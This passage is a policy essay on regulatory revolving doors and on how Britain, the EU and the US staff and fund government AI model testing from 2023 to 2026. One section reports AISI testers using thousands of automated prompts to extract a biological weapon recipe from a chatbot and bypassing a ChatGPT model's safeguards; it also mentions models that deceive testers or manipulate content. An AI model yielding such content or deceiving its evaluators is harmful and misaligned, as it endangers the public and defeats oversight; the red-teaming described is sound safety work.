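Patent examiners have more freedom than most officials to do someone a favour. Inventors usually apply through a law firm, and many examiners later join one of these firms. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn as much as $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired those examiners.

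Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firm that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant 70 of 100 applications would grant 79 to 82 from a future employer. These examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in that employer's ZIP code, presumably because those firms might have hired them too. The results hold when comparing the same examiner's decisions for different firms, so they cannot be explained only by lenient examiners being more likely to leave.

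Tabakovic and Wollmann also tested other explanations. Examiners could not easily pick out simple applications, since the USPTO assigns them almost at random within a technical specialty. The favours were largest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Firms might still have hired examiners who happened to like their work, so the economists looked at where each examiner had studied. Examiners often found jobs near their old university, and those who later left the USPTO had been more generous to firms in that area, while those who stayed had not. Later patents also cited the favoured patents 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that examiners had let weaker inventions through, though citations are a rough measure.

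The broadest study, *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), uses salary records from 2004 to 2021 that cover almost the whole civilian federal workforce. It looks for employees who keep their pay just below the level at which a lobbying restriction applies. Senior officials whose basic pay reaches that level, which was $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their old agency on a client's behalf for a year after leaving. Someone who hopes for a lobbying job therefore has a reason to stay just below it.

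Their method works by counting heads. Suppose that the general pattern of pay at an agency predicts 40 people in each $1,000 band near the line. In the five bands just below it there are 56 people each, which makes 5 × 16 = 80 too many. In the four bands just above it there are only 20 each, which makes 4 × 20 = 80 too few. The two figures match, so 80 people have apparently stayed below the line, some giving up as much as $4,000 a year. The pattern predicted 160 people in the four bands above, and the share who avoided them is

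1 − 80 ÷ 160 = 50 per cent.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found this kind of clustering at 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC, the FDIC and the OCC, but not at EPA. People at the margin gave up an average of $6,388 a year, and about half of the staff who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the limit kept their pay below it. That share is weak evidence about junior engineers, whose pay is nowhere near the limit. The SEC is a good test of whether the one-year ban causes the clustering, because its staff were exempt from the ban from 2003 until April 2014, and clustering appeared there only after the exemption ended.

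The end of the exemption also let the economists test lawyers' conduct. It made private jobs less attractive to SEC lawyers above the pay line, and their enforcement activity then rose compared with that of colleagues below it. This suggests that the prospect of private jobs had been holding them back. The findings about SEC trial lawyers seem to contradict this, but they measure how hard lawyers pressed cases that the SEC had already decided to bring, not the amount of enforcement. Both findings could hold if lawyers started fewer cases but still fought each one hard.

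### Why the results differ

Favours are easiest when one official can help one firm with little supervision, and safer when outsiders cannot easily judge the work. The official's next employer also matters. A firm that defends clients in court wants to hire officials who were skilled opponents, while a firm that needs a permit benefits more directly from a generous official.

| Officials | Can one person favour one firm? | Can outsiders judge the work? | Typical next employer | Result |
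|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyers | Partly, but small teams handle cases | Yes, from court records | Law firms that defend clients against the SEC | Mostly tougher |
| Bank regulators | Seldom in formal orders | Partly, since much supervision is confidential | Banks | No sign of leniency overall |
| Credit analysts | Yes, through a single company's rating | Later, when borrowers default or repay | Companies and banks whose debt they rate | Generous to the next employer before leaving |
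| Patent examiners | Yes, because supervisors rarely intervene | Hardly, except through citations years later | Law firms that file applications | Lenient |

The table fits this explanation, but differences in the data could also explain the pattern. The studies that found favours also had the most detailed data, on single decisions about single firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann remark that earlier work comparing states or periods had tended not to find capture. If researchers could match every confidential bank examination to the examiner's next job, they might find favours there too. The table is therefore not good evidence that bank supervisors are better than patent examiners at resisting the temptation to grant favours.

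The official who reads the virology report is more like the patent examiner than the SEC's trial lawyers. Companies send their reports in confidence, few outsiders could tell a generous reading from a fair one, and those companies are obvious next employers for the official. No study has data on such officials yet. An agency could make favours to companies harder by having at least two people sign each decision and by publishing its reasons.

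### Rules on leaving and joining

Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated, as PBS reported. American law is much milder. Former officials may never represent someone before their old agency on a matter they worked on personally. For two years, they also may not do so on matters that were pending under their responsibility in their last year. Senior staff are also banned from contacting their old agency for one year. Under a stricter rule, senior bank examiners may not take any pay for a year from a bank whose supervision they led. Former SEC staff must also tell the agency, for two years, when they represent someone before it.

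These rules mostly restrict contact with the agency and leave former officials free to give advice. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis in 2013, he could not appear before the agency for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still help colleagues and their clients behind the scenes.

GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), the review that Congress had ordered, checked how well the SEC enforced its own rules. More than 2,100 people had left the agency between 2006 and 2010. According to InvestmentNews' *Revolving-door study of SEC cites ethics-advice record*, GAO did not highlight systemic problems with former staff at regulated firms. GAO mainly criticized the SEC for not consistently recording the ethics advice it gave to departing staff, so the agency could not show that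 the advice had been sound. POGO studied the notices that former staff had filed and found that many did not say whether the person had received ethics clearance.

The evidence on whether exit rules change behaviour is mixed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite earlier research that found little effect on the commissioners who regulate American utilities, but a significant one on congressional staff. Using a model of federal employment, they estimate that extending the one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing the ban would raise leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. These effects are small, partly because staff can avoid the ban by turning down a pay rise. A ban based on a person's duties instead of salary would be harder to avoid, and its effects on leniency and recruitment might be larger.

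The best direct evidence on recruitment concerns politicians. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) compares American states before and after they introduced laws, passed at different times, that restrict legislators' later careers. In states with the laws, fewer new candidates ran, sitting legislators were less likely to leave, and more elections went uncontested. I would expect a ban to deter more recruits among specialists whose skills are worth most to the regulated firms, because it would close off most of their job market, while legislators can usually return to an old profession. But this study alone is not enough for an agency to assume that.

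Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that American officials must recuse themselves from matters that affect a firm while they are negotiating a job with it. New officials normally also stay out of matters involving a recent employer for a year. They cannot work on anything that affects their own finances, so they may have to sell shares, although the tax authorities let them postpone the tax on any gain. Selling is hardest for people who own shares in a private company, because they may not find a buyer.

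Recusal is a serious constraint on a regulator of a few large firms. If there are five firms, an expert from one of them cannot work on about a fifth of the agency's cases, the ones the expert knows best. It is unclear how much recusal protects the agency. In a small sample of 195 pairs of lawyers and cases, DeHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. More recent work by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee, on indirect ties between companies and the SEC staff who review their filings, is less reassuring. They write in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that loyalties may last longer and reach further than is assumed in rules of one or two years, which mainly cover direct ties.

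In October 2025 Britain closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which since 1975 had advised former ministers and the most senior civil servants on jobs they wanted to take within two years of leaving government. The committee could delay an appointment or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying, but it could not punish people who ignored it. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment, took over its work on civil servants, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over its work on ministers. Former ministers who seriously break the rules must now repay their severance pay, which is three months' ministerial salary and small next to what a company might offer. The change makes little difference to most technical specialists, because departments still decide on applications from staff below the top grades.

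## Governments hire people to test frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

Governments began hiring people to test frontier AI models only in 2023. These officials are too few and too recent for economists to study their careers as they can study those of patent examiners, so many of whom have left for law firms. That year the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. In November 2023 he launched AISI at a summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation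 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Commission opened the EU AI Office in 2024.

All three now employ people who can test models or judge tests run by others, but they differ greatly in size, rules and powers.

| | AISI (UK) | EU AI Office | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 140 (spring 2026) | Less than a third of AISI's number (mid-2026) |
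| Technical staff | About 90 (August 2025), more than 100 (June 2026) | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit, and some elsewhere (spring 2026) | – |
| Budget | £66m a year, about $89m (June 2026) | €46.5m, about $55m (2025) | About $15m (2026) |
| Pay | Up to £145,000, about $195,000, below the senior leaders (2026) | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | Federal ceiling of $195,200 on ordinary salaries (2025) |
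| Nationality | Almost any for technical posts (November 2026) | EU citizens only (2026) | Normally US citizens |
| Hiring | One or two skills tests, two to four interviews (November 2026) | Several months (2025) | – |
| Legal powers | None | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines (since 2 August 2026) | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary, before release | Can require it (since 2 August 2026) | Voluntary |

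The figures for AISI's headcount and the EU AI Office's budget and pay come from Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026, The New York Times reported that AISI had "roughly 100 employees", which probably counts only the technical staff. The EU office's budget covers much more than testing, since the office also promotes AI research and enforces other parts of the AI Act.

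### Why Britain hired faster

The AI Security Institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. It pays a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which works much like the special pay authorities of American financial regulators. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became its chair, told Transformer that freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let the institute operate like "great startups within government".

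This worked quickly. Petropoulos and Reddel reported in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that within three months of its founding, AISI had hired people with a combined 50 years of frontier lab experience. Geoffrey Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer.

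Recruits from abroad who have a visa may still have to wait for security clearance. Some posts need it, and it usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. A researcher who arrives from San Francisco can start testing a model at once but may wait years to see secret intelligence about the people who might misuse it. AISI's non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules.

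The EU AI Office has struggled more. Petropoulos and Reddel reported that it had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up. Both posts were still empty when Transformer reported on the office in 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Leadership vacancies also make it harder to hire researchers, because good candidates want to know whom they will work for.

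The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI researchers. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European specialists was very small and that many moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. The office is in Brussels, and the Commission also prefers a balance among 27 nationalities, although the staffing consultant András Baneth did not think any rule required one. Hiring took several months, and according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

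Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said that the salaries were good by the standards of almost any other sector but could not compete with those in AI. AISI cannot compete on salary either, because technical staff at the leading labs can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The New York Times reported that many of its staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that many of them do not plan to stay. Higher pay probably helps more by letting people who already want the work afford to take it than by outbidding the labs.

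The EU AI Office has grown anyway. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for it, told the European Parliament in spring 2026 that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission then invited applications for about 40 more posts during 2027, subject to the budget, in *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). If it fills all of them and nobody leaves, the office will have about 180 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

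The advertisement describes a team of legal officers, technology specialists and operations specialists. Legal officers need a law degree, two or three years' experience in fields such as competition, product safety or digital law, and knowledge of the legal problems that AI raises. Technology specialists can come from any of ten backgrounds, including model evaluation, computer security and AI hardware, and for them knowledge of law is only "an asset". The lawyers and technologists investigate possible breaches together in case teams. Operations specialists keep track of what each company has sent and look for inconsistencies and missed deadlines. The SEC seems to have had nobody in that role when two of its offices examined Madoff without knowing about each other's work.

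The contracts are a weaker point, because they last one year at first and can run for only six in total. Someone who joins in 2027 will have to leave by 2033, perhaps just after learning how each company tends to present its results. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost its supervisors' knowledge of JPMorgan's investment office when a reorganisation replaced the team. The AI Office will lose knowledge in the same way as contracts end, and it will need good handovers to limit the damage. Candidates must also register in a general EU recruitment database and pass a computer-based multiple-choice test, and passing does not guarantee a job.

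### What $15 million buys

CAISSI's money for 2026 consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. To see how many testers that would pay for, take AISI's top salary of about $195,000, which happens to be almost exactly the federal ceiling. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into each employee's pension. Applied to the whole salary, that gives a cost per head of

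$195,000 × 1.29 ≈ $251,000 a year.

The estimate is rough. AISI pays pension contributions only on the base salary, which makes the figure too high, but employers also pay for payroll taxes, equipment and offices, which makes it too low. If CAISSI spent everything on testers, it could employ

$15 million ÷ $251,000 ≈ 60 people.

They would have no computers to work on. If a quarter of the money went on computing, the number of staff would fall to about 45, including the necessary managers, lawyers and administrators. Good elicitation uses a lot of computing time, so an agency that economizes on computing is likely to underestimate what a model can do.

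Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, and the published budgets bear this out:

$89 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 5.9.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. That comparison includes the $10 million a year from Congress but not the loan. With or without the loan, the ratio of budgets understates the gap in computing. If AISI's 100 technical staff cost $251,000 each and its other 150 people cost half as much, its payroll would be about $44 million. That would leave about $45 million for computing, grants and everything else, which is three times CAISSI's whole budget. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public supercomputers, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page.

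The gap is about to widen, because the British government announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even spread over four years, that would add about $40 million a year.

CAISI is small, but Transformer reported that its staff were widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. A few excellent researchers can choose the right tests and spot a bad one, but they cannot test every important model when several companies release new ones every few months. If two of them leave, CAISI may lose its expertise in a whole subject. The FCC described the same problem to GAO when it had nearly 1,800 employees.

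### Access by consent and access by law

AISI has more than 100 testers but no right to make companies submit their models for testing. Companies give it access before release because they find the results useful or because refusing would look bad. In a session The New York Times watched, four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused direct requests, so they used a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. AISI shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

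According to the newspaper, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

Transformer compared the two institutes using the companies' published reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its models Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is some evidence that AISI does the work better, though companies choose what to publish, and CAISI's findings may have gone only to the companies or to other parts of the government.

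AISI depends on the companies' consent to test their models, and that consent has limits. The companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they trained and built their models, so the researchers have to infer much of this from a model's behaviour. Consent can also end for reasons unrelated to AISI. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading labs to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that access resumed after 17 days. The EU Code's guideline is at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a delay that long could use up more than half of the testing period. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation could give AISI a right to see the models.

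Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, require access to the models where necessary, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The White House could not remove this legal right of access by asking companies for a favour, though it could put pressure on Brussels. But the EU has fewer people who can use the access. A company can hand over a model with the least helpful documentation the law allows, and the office then needs staff who can run the tests themselves. The ideal arrangement would combine AISI's testers with the AI Office's powers, but no government has both yet.

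The American arrangement is weaker than the other two. CAISI has no legal power over the companies and tests their models under voluntary agreements. The administration has also drawn up a framework for vetting frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that taking part would be voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so only the participating companies would know the details. Outsiders could not then check whether an agency had followed its method or whether the method was sound.

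### CAISSI loses its directors and stops most of its reports

The American institute had an uncertain start under the Trump administration. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February 2025 that she was leaving, a few weeks after the director of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had left. NIST staff were expecting layoffs at the time. Fortune (2025) quoted Kelly's view that no other group in the federal government could match the institute's technical skill. When the administration renamed the institute that June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the institute continued testing models.

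In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as the next director, but he lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" before Burns had finished joining. Transformer reported that the White House had removed him, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic, and Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed his removal to his ties to the company. Anthropic had recently refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

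The accounts are compatible, since one describes the paperwork and the other the motive. Neither includes any complaint about Burns's ability. The government dropped Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, while the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He knew how to manage government science and had no obvious ties to the AI labs. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

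Two decisions in June showed how little CAISI's testing counted. The Commerce Department, CAISI's own parent, imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but according to Transformer the decision came out of a struggle among the president's senior advisers in which the evaluations had little influence. Then administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, said the pause would last while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) pointed out to the White House that the order gave tasks to the treasury secretary, the National Security Agency and CISA.

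Senator Budd's office (2026) said that more research from CAISSI would help American firms that build models and benchmarks. Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, did not present publication as a check on the companies. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked why the government had blocked the reports and why both directors had gone. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISSI would not publish its findings on how Chinese AI models manipulate content.

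The halt was partial. NIST lists later assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the second of which came out in August, as well as joint work with AISI. The Associated Press slightly overstated the halt when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI seems to have stopped publishing findings about American companies' models, which are the ones most people use.

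The court could order the FCC to release its power-line studies because they supported a rule. CAISI's work is advisory and it makes no rules, so a court has no similar reason to order the release of its reports. A freedom of information request is still possible, but the government could easily refuse much of it to protect companies' confidential data.

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks before, took over as acting head. CAISSI still had no permanent director on 8 November, 16 weeks after Fall resigned.

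In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run CAISI about six months earlier, around the time Burns arrived and left. The Associated Press later reported that officials had been asked to report to the White House informally.

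The case for the change is that CAISI had been too far from decision-makers. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some outsiders thought closer contact might bring CAISI more attention and money. The June dispute supports this case, since nobody with power had listened to the testers. Critics worry that officials might alter or bury findings to please the industry, and the halted reports are a good reason to take that seriously. Moving CAISI closer to the White House would make its test results more useful to the president but harder for anyone else to trust. Publishing the results would reduce this conflict.

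The White House also has few technical staff to read the results, so there may be nobody there to explain an evaluation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had already moved to an outside advisory council, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and that Cairncross's head of policy also planned to go.

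### From the labs to government and back

People who have worked in the labs know things an agency cannot learn from documents, such as how much effort a company normally puts into a test. They also have friends in the labs, feel loyalty to them and sometimes own shares in them. Conflict-of-interest rules deal with shares better than with friendship or loyalty.

Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and might soon reach $900 billion, according to The New York Times. At that valuation, a £10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth about £2 million, or somewhat less because companies issue new shares as they grow. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" and said he had a mortgage. His case shows that a person can remove a financial conflict completely, but few of the labs' employees will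 want to, because many hold much of their wealth in shares of companies that are still growing quickly. The more successful the company, the more money they give up by leaving it for a government.

Christiano gave up a position rather than money to join the American institute. In April 2024 he stepped down as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He was still the institute's head of AI safety in mid-2026, after two directors had left. His is the clearest case of someone who moved from a lab, brought expertise, dealt with the obvious conflict of interest, and stayed.

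Burns's case would have tested the rule that bars new officials from working on a recent employer's affairs for a year. CAISSI has had testing agreements with five leading companies, and Burns would have had to leave one of them, Anthropic, to a deputy. In June, when the government's quarrel with Anthropic was at its height, CAISSI's director would have had to stand aside from the most important case of the year. That is a real drawback, but he could still have worked on the other four companies. When he was removed, CAISSI lost his knowledge of all five. His removal also warned other researchers that a former employer's quarrel with the administration could end their government careers within a week.

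People also move from government to AI companies. Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025 and led its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. Sunak, who had created AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October. Britain's advisory committee on such jobs told him not to lobby the British government for them until two years after he left office, but the companies could still use his advice on how governments think. The job does not seem to have changed his public view of AISI, since he told The New York Times in 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

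Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, advised Boris Johnson on science and technology when Johnson was British prime minister. Willison (2026) noted reports in June that Graham was about to meet the Commerce Department in Washington about the export controls. Cooling-off rules did not apply because Graham had worked for a different government. The leading labs deal with several governments at once, so a rule that protects one government from its former staff does not protect the others from them.

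Some staff moves raise little worry about companies. Friederike Grosse-Holz's move from AISI to the EU AI Office, for example, kept knowledge of testing in public service. The office also hired Simon Möller from Google, and at least two of its staff went to AISI in 2025. But moves between public bodies do not increase the number of public testers, and Britain's higher pay will tend to draw people away from Brussels.

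AISI has also had turnover. In June 2026 its website named an interim director, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist, a research director and a chair, and at least three of the five had changed jobs within five months. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By 30 November de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were writing as AISI's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. The careers page now calls Irving the former chief scientist.

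Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave AISI's testers direct access to the prime minister. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Making a departing leader vice-chair is a sensible way to keep some of their knowledge, although a vice-chair does not direct the testing.

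AISI therefore lost as many leaders in 2026 as CAISI did, but the British government increased AISI's budget that autumn and nobody ordered it to stop publishing. AISI also keeps some of its knowledge when people leave, because new recruits can start with the tests that earlier ones wrote in Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, also use Inspect.

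The larger conflict of interest at AISI may be institutional. It depends on the companies for access, privately reports faults to them, and shares much of its research only with them and certain government agencies. Nobody has accused it of softening a result, but, as with the patent examiners, outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did. Publishing more of the results, even some months late, would help with that problem, though selling shares would not solve it.

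### The FTC, New York and the Tech Force

Most American officials with legal power over AI companies work outside CAISI. The FTC can order a company to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and in 2026 it used its consumer protection powers to open inquiries into AI companies. But it has few testers, and the government's best ones work at CAISI, which cannot compel companies to provide anything. Lending CAISI staff to the FTC for particular cases would be the easiest way to combine testing skill with legal power, though companies might then be less willing to give CAISI their models voluntarily.

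In October President Trump named four officials, Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, who leads it, is the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. Andrew Ferguson became chairman of the FTC in 2025. Such members bring their own agencies' powers, so the Force may matter more than its legal position suggests. It can coordinate agencies, but it does not add people to test AI models.

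New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state agreed to place an office to oversee these developers inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Under California's law of the same year, developers send incident reports to the state's emergency services office instead.

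Choosing a financial regulator makes sense for staffing. The department charges firms for the cost of supervising them, so it depends less on the legislature's yearly budget than most state agencies do. Since 2017 it has enforced a cybersecurity rule that requires banks and insurers to report serious incidents, also within 72 hours, so it already has people who can read a technical account of a failure and ask what the company left out. Those people know about stolen passwords and weak networks, but the office will need some specialists of its own to understand a model that deceives its testers. It will have to recruit them in the same city as the banks, hedge funds and technology companies that the FDIC struggled to compete with.

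The largest federal recruitment scheme is the US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office launched in December 2025 under Scott Kupor, one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. It set out to hire about 1,000 engineers and other specialists for two years, at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000, close to what AISI pays. Companies including Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed up as partners and agreed to consider the recruits for jobs afterwards.

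The scheme uses the revolving door to recruit. The prospect of a job at a leading company should attract able young engineers, and research on SEC lawyers suggests that it can also make people work harder. Most of the work is building software and modernising agencies' systems, where a future employer's interests hardly matter. They would matter a great deal if recruits went to CAISI or the FTC and tested the models of companies that had already agreed to consider hiring them. Those recruits would need clear rules on recusal from the start, or a promise to work only on other companies' models. Even without that problem, a scheme for the whole government may send few people to the agencies that oversee AI. The CyberCorps scholarships, which also supplied the whole government, sent very few graduates to regulators.

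## Training routes into AI law and governance, 2023 to 2026

The Tech Force recruits engineers for the whole government. People who want to work on AI policy or AI law in particular have mostly relied on paid fellowships run by charities. Others have learned in law schools, through a certificate from the privacy profession, or on the job at AI companies and law firms.

### Technical people in federal offices

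The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work in the federal government since 1973. TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed technologists in Congress since 2015. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, focuses on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies.

| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Mostly federal agencies, some congressional offices | Congress | Agencies, Congress and think tanks |
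| Length | A year or more | 10 months | 6 or 12 months, sometimes renewed |
| Entry | Usually a doctorate in science or engineering | Two to six years' technical experience | Expertise in the technology, no policy experience needed |
| Pay (annual rate) | – | $78,000 | $78,000 to more than $190,000 |
| Latest class | 148 (2025–26) | 15 (2026) | 35 (2026) |
| Staying on, by the programme's own count | – | Over two-thirds in the public sector | Over 90% in policy or government |

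The AAAS figures come from AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Horizon's terms come from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026), and TechCongress's terms come from its *Congressional innovation Fellowship*. The size of Horizon's class comes from a job advertisement on MisuJob.

All three choose people for what they already know and then teach them how government works. Horizon's fellows train part-time from January to March, mostly online, in how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. They then spend two months finding a host, which directs their work. The training does not teach them to run model evaluations or read a statute as a lawyer would, so fellows who can do either learned it elsewhere.

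Host offices get a specialist without paying a salary. A senior Horizon fellow earns about as much as the federal ceiling allows, so the fellowship works like a donor-funded special pay authority. It can also move faster than a government scheme. In July 2026 Horizon advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which would put experienced people into executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security, according to Opportunity Desk. But fellowship funding lasts a year or two, and then the office has to find a salary or lose the person.

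Horizon's figure of over 90 per cent is hard to interpret because it includes think tanks as well as government. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reported at an earlier stage in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service, but thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. That caution is sensible because applicants to such fellowships usually want a policy career already.

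TechCongress also publishes a narrower figure, which is more useful. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 35 fellows, out of 130, who became full-time congressional staff:

35 ÷ 130 ≈ 27 per cent.

None of the three figures shows how many fellows went to an agency that oversees AI companies. Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress once looked only for technologists with science and engineering backgrounds, but has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists, and in 2026 also looked for legal experience. TechCongress's three focus areas for 2027 are climate and energy, government services, and science policy, so the program is only partly a route into AI.

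### Research fellowships for lawyers

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with offices in Washington and Cambridge, England, runs the best-known programme for lawyers. Its American summer fellowship lasts ten weeks and pays $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for people who move to Washington, according to LawAI. Fellows work with a mentor on a project such as a law review article or a policy brief. They need a background in American law or comparable experience, but no knowledge of AI.

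LawAI's European programme has similar rules. A third track, on longer-term legal questions, accepts computer scientists, economists and others. One economist on it developed a simple model in which budgets and government sanctions lead badly behaved AI agents to act normally. Anyone who wants to do technical research on that track must find their own technical supervisor (LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*). The fellowships therefore mainly produce lawyers who understand the policy debates about AI. GovAI, a research organisation that is not limited to lawyers, runs a three-month fellowship in Washington, also built around a research project (GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*).

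Applications for LawAI's fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report does not give the number of people accepted, so outsiders cannot calculate the acceptance rate or the cost per fellow. LawAI spent $5.1 million on all its work in 2025.

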